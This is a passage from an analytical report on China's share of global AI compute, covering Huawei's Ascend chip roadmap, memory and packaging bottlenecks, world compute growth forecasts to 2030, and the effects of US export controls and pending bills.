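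| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | DT early 2027, PR mid-2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 2.0 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | – | – | – |

AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. These dates affect Epoch AI's claim that Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip will grow from 6.75-fold to about 17.5-fold in 2027, because the larger figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. Rubin's lead over the 960DT would be about 8.75-fold.

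An earlier launch doesn't necessarily mean more compute. The large systems built around the 960 aren't due until the third and fourth quarters of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

While HBM is scarce, making the 960 could reduce Huawei's total compute. The 288 GB of HBM in one 960 would be enough for three 950DTs with 96 GB each. Together, the three older chips would have 1.5 H100e of compute and 12 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 1.0 H100e and 9.6 terabytes per second for the 960. The newer chip makes sense if customers need more speed and memory in each package, or if packaging becomes the constraint instead of HBM.

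Huawei might avoid this problem by making many 960PRs. Its 2025 plan had only one version of the 960, but the new names follow the pattern of the 950PR and 950DT. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the 960PR, like the 950PR, doesn't use HBM. If so, estimates based only on Chinese HBM will miss even more of Huawei's output.

LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack processor dies vertically, is its most ambitious idea but will come too late to matter much for a 2030 projection. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Epoch AI expects Huawei to practise on phone processors and first use the technique in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Phone dies are much easier to start with, since about half of two-die phone stacks would work at the defect density Epoch AI uses as an example, compared with about 1% of stacks made from very large AI dies. Nvidia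 reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

### Large linked systems

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs and has about 295 H100e of compute. Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s has about 180 H100e, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips. Linking chips can reduce the time they spend waiting for data, but it does not change their rated compute, so it adds nothing to the 880,000 H100e.

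The size of a system is a poor guide to how well its chips are connected. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed, 900 gigabytes per second each. Huawei built the same kind of network for 384 chips, at 400 gigabytes per second. It can't do this for the 8,192-chip Atlas 950, which has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system. Each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

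Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip less to store, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could compete well with such models if its software keeps most of the traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to check.

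The systems have also been smaller than planned. The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 华尔街见闻. Huawei's 2025 plan was for an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips that would perform 30 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Converge Digest. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports that the Atlas 960 Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and performs 8 quintillion operations per second. Huawei may offer larger versions later, or it may have decided that smaller systems are more practical.

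Reports disagree about which Ascend chip is in the 1,000 or so systems Huawei has sold. 华尔街见闻 writes that more than 1,000 Ascend 950 systems are in use, but at 1,024 chips each, they would contain over a million 950s, more than Huawei could have made by September. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the 1,000 figure for 910C systems instead. At 384 chips each, they would contain about 384,000 910Cs, which is plausible.

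### Rated and realised performance

Rated speed probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do in training and may understate what they can do when running models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates how many Ascends match one GB300, which is Nvidia's B300 paired with an Nvidia CPU. The last column applies those ratios to all 1.5 million Ascends and treats Nvidia's 23 million H100e as 9.2 million GB300s.

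| Task | Ascends per GB300 | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | 3 to 5 | 3.3% to 5.4% |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 | 1.6% to 2.0% |

The range for running models is probably too generous to Huawei, because half of its chips are 950PRs, which are slow at generating text. Cunningham estimates Nvidia's lead over the 950DT alone at about three to one, compared with five to one by rated 8-bit speed. Much of the difference arises because Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is only twofold.

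Cunningham estimates the training ratio with a model rather than a direct test. The model starts from Huawei's report that one training run on about 6,000 Ascends used 30% of their rated arithmetic speed, then allows for failures and delays in communication. McGuire cites a smaller shortfall from DeepSeek researchers, who found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, though its rating would suggest nearly 80%.

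Software accounts for part of the shortfall. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Software can make a large difference even on the same hardware. In one comparison Epoch AI cites, changing the program that serves a model raised a GB300 rack's output almost fivefold.

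That also means Huawei has room to improve without making more chips. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have good reason to tune their models for Ascends, and the problems they find help Huawei fix CANN. The food delivery company Meituan has already trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably 910Bs or similar. If so, the cluster had only about 17,000 H100e, and the final run would have taken about 33 days. Large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, though DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their most important runs on Nvidia hardware.

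### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, which equals Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's whole Horinger campus. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in July that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, so the plan would be a tenfold increase.

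Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, describes DeepSeek's cluster as gigawatt-scale. Cunningham puts the power draw of 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix systems at about 23 megawatts. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would draw only about 230 megawatts, so the gigawatt figure probably refers to a later expansion.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days to train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A cluster of 160,000 would take about 15 days if the chips worked together just as efficiently, but that efficiency is harder to maintain as a cluster grows.

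The order would use up half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei may not deliver most of them until 2027. The first 950DT cluster began operating only in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost 1 billion yuan, enough for at most 4,000 cards at the September price of 250,000 yuan. DeepSeek is already using some 950DTs to serve its V4.1-Flash model, as 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026) reports, but that doesn't require many. If all 320,000 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 710,000 H100e, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

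## Growth of the world total

China can add AI chips quickly and still lose share, because the rest of the world is adding them too. Ignoring chips that wear out, next year's share is:

**Next year's share = (old Chinese stock + Chinese additions) / (old world stock + world additions)**

ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, or 14% of the world's 20 million. If China's stock doubled to 5.6 million in a year while the world total tripled to 60 million, China's share would fall by a third, to 9.3%. The same growth rates would reduce any starting share by a third.

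To hold its share, China would also have to triple its stock, adding 5.6 million H100e instead of 2.8 million. That is 14% of the year's new compute, the same as its share of the stock at the start of the year.

A 10% error in the world total changes China's estimated share about as much as a 10% error in China's own compute. Errors in the growth rate are worse because they compound. If the world total grows threefold a year for five years instead of 2.5-fold, it ends up about 2.5 times as large as it otherwise would, and the same Chinese stock makes up a 60% smaller share.

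### Measured growth

Compute sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. According to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the stock of compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the latest year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e. The stock is still growing more than 2.5-fold a year because the surge of 2023 made each year's sales very large compared with the existing stock. If sales grew 2.5-fold every year for long enough, the stock would grow at that rate too. The table extends the 2025 estimate backwards using Epoch AI's quarterly data, and forwards by assuming that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

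| Year | Added (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 7 | 4.2× |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026, on trend | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027, on trend | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

The older growth rates for the stock are also somewhat too high because the starting stock omits some earlier sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022 and the other designers only from 2024. Those other designers supplied about a quarter of the compute added in the first quarter of 2024. Extending the 3.3-fold rate to 2030 will overstate the world total and understate China's share.

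The estimate of 33 million H100e for 2026 looks reasonable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million that year, and Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, which suggests a total of about 35 million. Shipments of Google's chips are also growing quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, Google's supplier, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

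It is less clear whether growth is already slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will go from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. That is 2.1-fold growth a year, which assumes some slowing.

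Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts growth in the world's total memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for compute. On those figures, China would have had to increase its bandwidth faster than its compute to hold its share of both. Counting only chips that are running lowers the world total at the end of 2025 from 20 million H100e to 16 million if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If China's stock was growing more slowly than the world's, its total would fall by a smaller percentage, so its share of running chips may be slightly higher than its share of chips sold.

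### Forecasts to 2030

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e, drawing 62 gigawatts, by the end of 2027. It got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chips by a 1.65-fold annual increase in the number made. Its longer-range forecast reaches 435 gigawatts by 2030.

So far the compute forecast has been a little low. It gave 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, when the actual total was about 20 million, and 40 million for the end of 2026, when the total will be 53 million on the current trend. The forecast leaves out weak chips such as the H20, but those add little compute. The power forecast was much too low, at 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025, when the actual figure was about 30.

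The 435 gigawatts is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast, in which growth in chip production slows to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If new capacity in gigawatts grew at that rate, the total would reach only about 220 gigawatts in 2030. To reach 435, new capacity would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, so either the longer-term projection omits the slowdown or it assumes that each chip draws much more power.

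Europe 2031 forecasts slower growth, to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. In its forecast, annual growth in power falls from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. According to an earlier version of the forecast, the 370-gigawatt figure extends the AI Futures Project's curve by a year, after that project cut its own figure for 2030 to 300 gigawatts.

These paths must be converted to H100e before they can be compared with the other estimates. The world's 20 million H100e used about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The table is based on the assumptions that the average chip improves at the same rate and that the forecasts are year-end figures. For illustration only, it also shows China's stock doubling every year, from 2.8 million H100e to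 90 million.

| World path | Gigawatts, end of 2030 | World stock, H100e | China's share if its stock doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | about 600 | 2.2 billion | 4% |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 435 | 1.6 billion | 6% |
| AI Futures Project's later figure, used by Europe 2031 | 300 | 1.1 billion | 8% |

China's share is twice as large in the bottom row as in the top row, although the number of Chinese chips is the same in both. To keep a 14% share, China would need about 300 million H100e in the top row and 150 million in the bottom row.

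The efficiency assumption matters as much as the choice of path. Part of the past improvement came from lower-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from that are gone. If efficiency improved by 25% a year instead of 40%, 300 gigawatts would run only about 600 million H100e, and China would keep its share by doubling its stock every year.

### Lithography, memory and money

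Europe 2031 gives EUV lithography as the main reason for slower growth. It assumes the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to print 780 to 870 gigawatts' worth of AI chips from 2026 onwards. It also assumes half of that capacity goes to AI, which gives 390 to 430 gigawatts, and calls this a conservative upper bound.

Assuming that half of EUV capacity goes to AI doesn't look conservative. Enverus, an energy-analytics firm, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and expects about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would print 235 to 260 gigawatts of AI chips, and the total in 2031 would be under 300 gigawatts, well short of 370. AI's share could exceed 30%, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for capacity, but Europe 2031's path needs about 40%.

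In its base case, Enverus projects that AI chip production will reach 25 gigawatts a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. This probably counts only the power drawn by the chips, because Enverus's figure of 1.2 gigawatts for 2023 is close to the 1.1 gigawatts in Epoch AI's data for chips sold that year. Whole data centres draw about twice as much, so the base case implies about 50 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2030. Reaching 300 gigawatts, the lowest total in the table, would take an average of 54 gigawatts a year from 2026, so Enverus's base case would fall below every row.

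Memory and packaging are currently in shorter supply than lithography capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. They could therefore get more processor wafers by outbidding other customers, but getting more memory or packaging required new factories.

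TSMC showed that packaging can expand quickly. Its capacity went from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that memory then became the bottleneck and expects it to remain one through 2027, although Enverus still names packaging. After that, processor wafers should matter more. If AI's use of them grew 1.65-fold a year from 12% of today's output, it would take all of that output in a little over four years. TSMC is expanding, and planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

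A worldwide shortage of EUV machines or memory would probably raise China's share, because it would slow Nvidia and Google more than Huawei. SMIC already works without EUV machines, and Huawei increasingly has to use Chinese memory. A shortage would also leave fewer Nvidia chips for Chinese companies to smuggle or rent, which would offset some of the gain.

The spending required rules out the fastest growth path more clearly than any limit on machinery does. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year. For sales of compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow 1.9-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.3) and reach about $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

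The 300-gigawatt path is much cheaper. Growing 2.2-fold from 30 gigawatts would add about 36 gigawatts in 2026. If that year's $1 trillion pays for this addition, the whole path costs about $7.5 trillion over five years, or an average of $1.5 trillion a year. This is still a lot for companies whose finances are already stretched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large American cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both can be right, since companies can borrow for a few years, but they probably can't do so for a path that needs spending to double every year.

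### Whether electricity favours China

Differences in electricity supply may not change China's share of global AI compute very much, even if the common argument is right that the United States will run short of power for its data centres while China, which builds power plants much faster, has electricity to spare.

China's compute is limited by its supply of chips rather than electricity. Its designers' entire 2026 output, at most about 1.2 million H100e, would draw roughly 2.5 gigawatts before cooling if it used as much power per H100e as Cottier and Bye's figures imply for Huawei's Horinger site. By comparison, Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates alone. Cheap power makes it easier for China to run inefficient chips, but does not make up for the chip shortage.

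The part of the argument about the United States is stronger, at least for the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project expected AI to use 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, only about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. If the world total reached 300 gigawatts in 2030 and the United States still had 72% of it, the share Epoch AI's customs data suggest it has had of compute added since 2022, American data centres would need about 216 gigawatts, or 16% of the same capacity. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concludes that bottlenecks are already making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

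An American power shortage wouldn't necessarily shrink the world total, because Nvidia can sell the chips to buyers in places with enough electricity. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of large announced projects outside the United States, China and Europe, and expects another 21 gigawatts in Europe by 2031. It also says that its own proposals to build more data centres in Europe would mostly move chips there from elsewhere, because chipmakers are already producing nearly as much as they can.

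Even if a fifth of all American chips stayed in the country and sat idle, the world would have only about 14% less working compute, and a Chinese share of 14% would rise to a little over 16%. Operators would also switch off their oldest chips first. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so replacing old chips adds compute without adding power.

There is little sign that a lack of power kept many chips out of use up to mid-2026. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, and by late that year installation took only weeks. The three big memory makers had also sold nearly everything they could make, and some customers were offering to pay for new production lines. They would have less reason to do that if they expected the finished chips to sit unused. According to Longport, an investor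 news service, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also thinks data centres can be built much faster than chip factories, and expects factory space to be a constraint until 2030.

Limited electricity would raise China's share only if it slowed compute growth in the rest of the world to below China's own. If chips deliver 40% more compute per watt each year, compute grows by a factor about 1.4 times that of power. If China doubled its stock every year, it would gain share only if power for everyone else's AI grew by less than about 43% a year. Power growth on the 300-gigawatt path averages 58% a year. If China's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, which is closer to what Huawei's memory supply allows, the threshold would fall to about 7%.

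## How changes in export policy alter the projections

American policy affects every source of Chinese compute, so a forecast that assumes current rules will last leaves out much of the uncertainty. A few analysts have projected the effects of different policies. Their results for a single year range from the United States gaining 49 times as much new compute as China to it gaining slightly less than China.

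### Nine scenarios for 2026

In October 2025 Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how such sales would change each country's new compute in 2026. It assumed that American designers would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents that year and Chinese designers 167,000. It also assumed that the United States would get 75% of the American chips that didn't go to China, and its partners 25%. All nine of its results follow from one formula:

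**US lead = 0.75 × (American output − chips diverted to China) / (Chinese output + American chips reaching China)**

If supply is elastic, manufacturers fill Chinese orders by making extra chips, and if it is inelastic, they fill them by diverting chips from other customers. The last column below uses the same inputs to convert the results to China's share of the world's new compute.

| Scenario | Chips reaching China, as a share of planned American output | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply | China's share of new compute |
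|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0% | 31× | 31× | 2% |
| No exports, some smuggling | 4% | 11.7× | 11.2× | 6% |
| B30A sales, conservative | 16% | 4.0× | 3.3× | 16–18% |
| B30A sales, baseline | 28% | 2.4× | 1.7× | 24–30% |
| Sales by all American designers | 45% | 1.6× | 0.9× | 32–46% |

In the bottom row with inelastic supply, China gains 1.1 times as much as the United States. (The published text gives 31% as the share of planned output in the elastic version of that scenario, but only 45% produces a 1.6-fold lead.)

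In the conservative case, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which matches the share of revenue Nvidia earned from China before the 2022 controls. The baseline uses 45% because several makers of chipmaking tools earned well over 40% of their revenue from China when Chinese factories were stockpiling in 2024. For smuggling, the Institute for Progress took CNAS's estimate for 2024 and assumed that smugglers would get the same percentage of a larger output. The result is 276,000 B300-equivalents, which is more than China's own production, so smuggling just 4% of output cuts the American lead by almost two-thirds.

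Trump decided in November 2025 not to allow exports of the B30A, which rules out the bottom three rows of the table for 2026. Evidence of smuggling rules out the top row. Nanos and colleagues found enough trade in 2026 to pay for roughly 220,000 smuggled chips. If all of them were B300s, the lead would be about 13-fold under the formula.

Newer inputs give nearly the same result. If the world adds 33 million H100e in 2026, with 1.15 million supplied by Chinese designers and 550,000 smuggled into China, then China gets 5% of the new compute and the American lead is about 14-fold. Neither calculation counts the chips Chinese companies rent abroad as Chinese compute.

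### What large H200 sales would have done

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise in December for the H200, with a new baseline. Without exports or smuggling, the American lead in new compute would be 21-fold if Nvidia's Blackwell chips did 8-bit arithmetic and 49-fold if they did 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 doesn't support. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the lead to between 1.3-fold and 4.0-fold at 8 bits, or between 2.1-fold and 6.7-fold at 4 bits. These ranges assume that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on B30As, plus up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and get 70% as much compute per dollar.

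McGuire estimates that if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce domestically in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The comparison uses the aggressive case for Huawei's production to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales, but Huawei still makes only about 2 million H100e in 2027 in that case.

The date now looks early, if anything. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese HBM at just under 1 million H100e. Even including chips without HBM and chips from other Chinese designers, the total would be well below 3 million.

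McGuire's export figure is more dated, because he wrote before BIS capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate of around 2 million H200s for US sales, which would put the cap near 1 million, close to CNAS's figure of 890,000. Sellers must also certify that American customers have sufficient supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If BIS enforces that condition strictly, sales to China should be closer to the elastic case.

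The table adds different numbers of H200s to the 1.7 million H100e that China gets in 2026 from domestic chip designers and smuggling. It assumes that supply is inelastic, so the world's new compute stays at 33 million H100e and chips sold to China leave fewer for other buyers.

| H200s reaching the mainland in 2026 | China's new compute (million H100e) | Share of the world's new compute |
|---|---|---|
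| None | 1.7 | 5.2% |
| 100,000, probably more than actually arrived | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 890,000, the cap | 2.6 | 7.8% |
| 3 million, McGuire's scenario | 4.7 | 14.2% |

In December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that the effect of allowing more chip exports to China would depend on their volume. Millions of chips could dramatically change the AI race, it argued, while a big announcement followed by slow deliveries would matter far less. Deliveries have been slow, mostly because Beijing has limited them.

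Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that export rules should protect America's lead in total compute instead of keeping China a chip generation behind. Cost estimates support their argument. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster of B300s for about 20% more money using B30As, or about 50% more using H200s. A government that cares enough can cover the extra cost, but it can't legally buy more chips than a quantity limit allows.

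### The rules and bills of late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts rented compute. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, and gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to convince a foreign factory that their processors aren't restricted AI chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes four bills that Congress is considering.

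None of these sources estimates how much compute each measure would remove, so the last column gives rough upper limits from other analysts' published figures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect | Rough upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule: remote access | In force | Less rented compute | All 1.03 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count |
| BIS rule: five countries | In force | Less smuggling and renting | No estimate |
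| BIS rule: foreign factories | In force | Fewer foreign-made dies for Chinese designers | No estimate |
| Remote Access Security Act | House has passed it | Less rented compute | Whatever the BIS rule leaves |
| Chip Security Act (tracking of chips) | House committee has passed it | Less smuggling | About 550,000 H100e a year |
| AI Overwatch Act | Leaders have agreed to add it to the defence bill | No legal Blackwell sales | The B30A scenarios |
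| MATCH Act (chipmaking tools) | Before Congress | Slower growth of Chinese output | Part of the gap between Rhodium's domestic scenarios, below |

If Chinese companies had lost all their rented chips at the end of 2025, their share of the world's compute would have been 9% instead of 14%. The rule will probably reduce their share by much less. BIS will consider licences case by case, and it has exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for each user. ByteDance, probably the largest Chinese renter, runs one of the world's biggest recommender systems. Nobody has published how much of its rented capacity is used for recommendations and how much for training language models.

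Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have already told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers on order, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. New rentals may therefore fall faster than existing ones.

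The new rule covers exports and transfers of chips to overseas data centres, so it may not apply to a Chinese company that uses chips located in the United States, a practice that Nanos and colleagues say is legal. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over remote access to chips.

In the Institute for Progress's 31-fold scenario, smuggling fails because of the kind of enforcement that the Chip Security Act proposes. Perfect enforcement is unlikely, but at 2026 volumes it would remove almost a third of the new compute that China gets from smugglers and its own designers combined.

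The MATCH Act would extend controls on chipmaking tools to subsidiaries and front companies, and press allies to adopt similar limits. Its effect depends on what Chinese factories still have to import. The Institute for Progress notes that most Chinese buyers could still get ASML's NXT:1980, a lithography machine good enough for 7-nanometre processors and advanced HBM. It cites an analyst who doubts that China will make competitive machines of this type within ten years. A ban would have little effect on output in 2027, because the factories have already installed some machines and stockpiled others. It would matter more for 2029 and 2030, when the forecasts depend on CXMT having several times its present HBM capacity.

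At least some of the bills are likely to pass. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in mid-November that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for adding chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed for three bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. The Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, which would rule out anything like the B30A scenarios until about mid-2028.

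In July 2026, when US lawmakers first moved to add three chip curbs to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). So far, China's refusal to let in most of the H200s has changed the compute totals far more than its statements have. That refusal lowers China's own share, so forecasters can't assume that Chinese retaliation would raise it.

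### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects the effects of export policy to the end of the decade. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

On the transactional path, Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting compute but steers them to the big American cloud companies. The American lead peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and then falls. On the enforcement path, the government cracks down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the lead rises from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030, the result on either path depends heavily on China's own chip factories.

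| Growth of Chinese chip output | Transactional path, 2030 | Enforcement path, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3× (33%) | 5× (20%) |
| Weak | 5× (20%) | 17× (6%) |

The jump from 5-fold to 17-fold represents about the same amount of compute as the one from 3-fold to 5-fold, although it looks much larger. If the American total is the same in every case, enforcement reduces China's compute by an amount equal to 13% or 14% of that total in both rows. Strong domestic growth adds the same amount in both columns. On Rhodium's numbers, access policy and the success of Chinese factories therefore matter about equally in 2030. This is only approximate because the published ratios are rounded. Chips that Chinese companies rent in American data centres may also be counted in both countries' totals.

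Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between the two paths is more likely than either one. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House would keep the government from committing to one path. That probably puts the 2030 lead between 3-fold and 17-fold, a wide range because the policy is still so open.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

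Rhodium Group's table treats domestic growth as independent of export policy, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes. In Rhodium's summary of his argument, tighter controls would speed up China's progress to self-reliance, while sales would keep it dependent on American compute. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that Beijing would rather have its companies buy domestic chips even when they are worse, so the American ban furthered Beijing's own aim.

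The Institute for Progress and McGuire argue that because Huawei already sells everything it can make, American chip sales would add to China's compute without replacing domestic chips. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2025 that China's 2026 memory output would be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. It also estimated the American side's advantage in working processor wafers at 170 to 180 times, assuming Chinese yields of 5% to 20%. At a 40% yield, the advantage would be under 60 times. The argument still holds with this lower figure because memory is scarcer than processors.

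Opponents of chip sales also argue that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, by reserving parts of the market for them. The Institute for Progress cited a forecast that SMIC would increase its output of Ascend dies 2.75-fold during 2026, and saw no reason to think American sales would make SMIC cut back.

At the cap of 890,000 H200s, sales would lower China's total for 2026 only if they also cut Chinese designers' output by more than three-quarters. At McGuire's 3 million, sales would raise that total even if domestic production stopped entirely. Huang's case must therefore depend on later years, when Chinese chipmakers could have less money and experience because of the sales they lost.

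The closest thing to a test came after April 2025, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the H20. They bought more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in about three months, and large companies kept renting compute abroad. Huawei did sell more chips, but mostly by drawing on its stockpiles of foreign-made dies and memory, which extra demand couldn't have created. In 2026 the quoted price of a 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, as happens when buyers compete for a supply that can't grow quickly. This evidence favours the argument about bottlenecks, at least over a year or two.

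The longer record supports Huang more. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024. But the United States was restricting tools and foreign manufacturing as well as finished chips, so Huawei would have needed its own factories even if every Chinese company could have bought H100s. The controls as a whole probably pushed China to build more capacity, but it's much less clear that selling finished chips would now slow that expansion. CXMT, which makes the scarcest part, earns its money from ordinary memory and doesn't need AI chip sales to pay for expansion.

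Both sides have found Beijing's behaviour hard to predict. McGuire thought the ban on H20 purchases was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and the Institute for Progress expected such restrictions to end soon or narrow. Washington then approved a far better chip, and about 600,000 of them ended up waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwells, but it has gone without a lot of compute to do so.

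China can't become dependent on chips it won't import, which is equally a problem for Nvidia. Chinese opinion on importing them is divided. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that wants the most advanced foreign chips, arguing that Chinese AI would otherwise fall behind. Beijing has reportedly compromised by allowing some H200s for training, which leaves domestic chipmakers most of their market.

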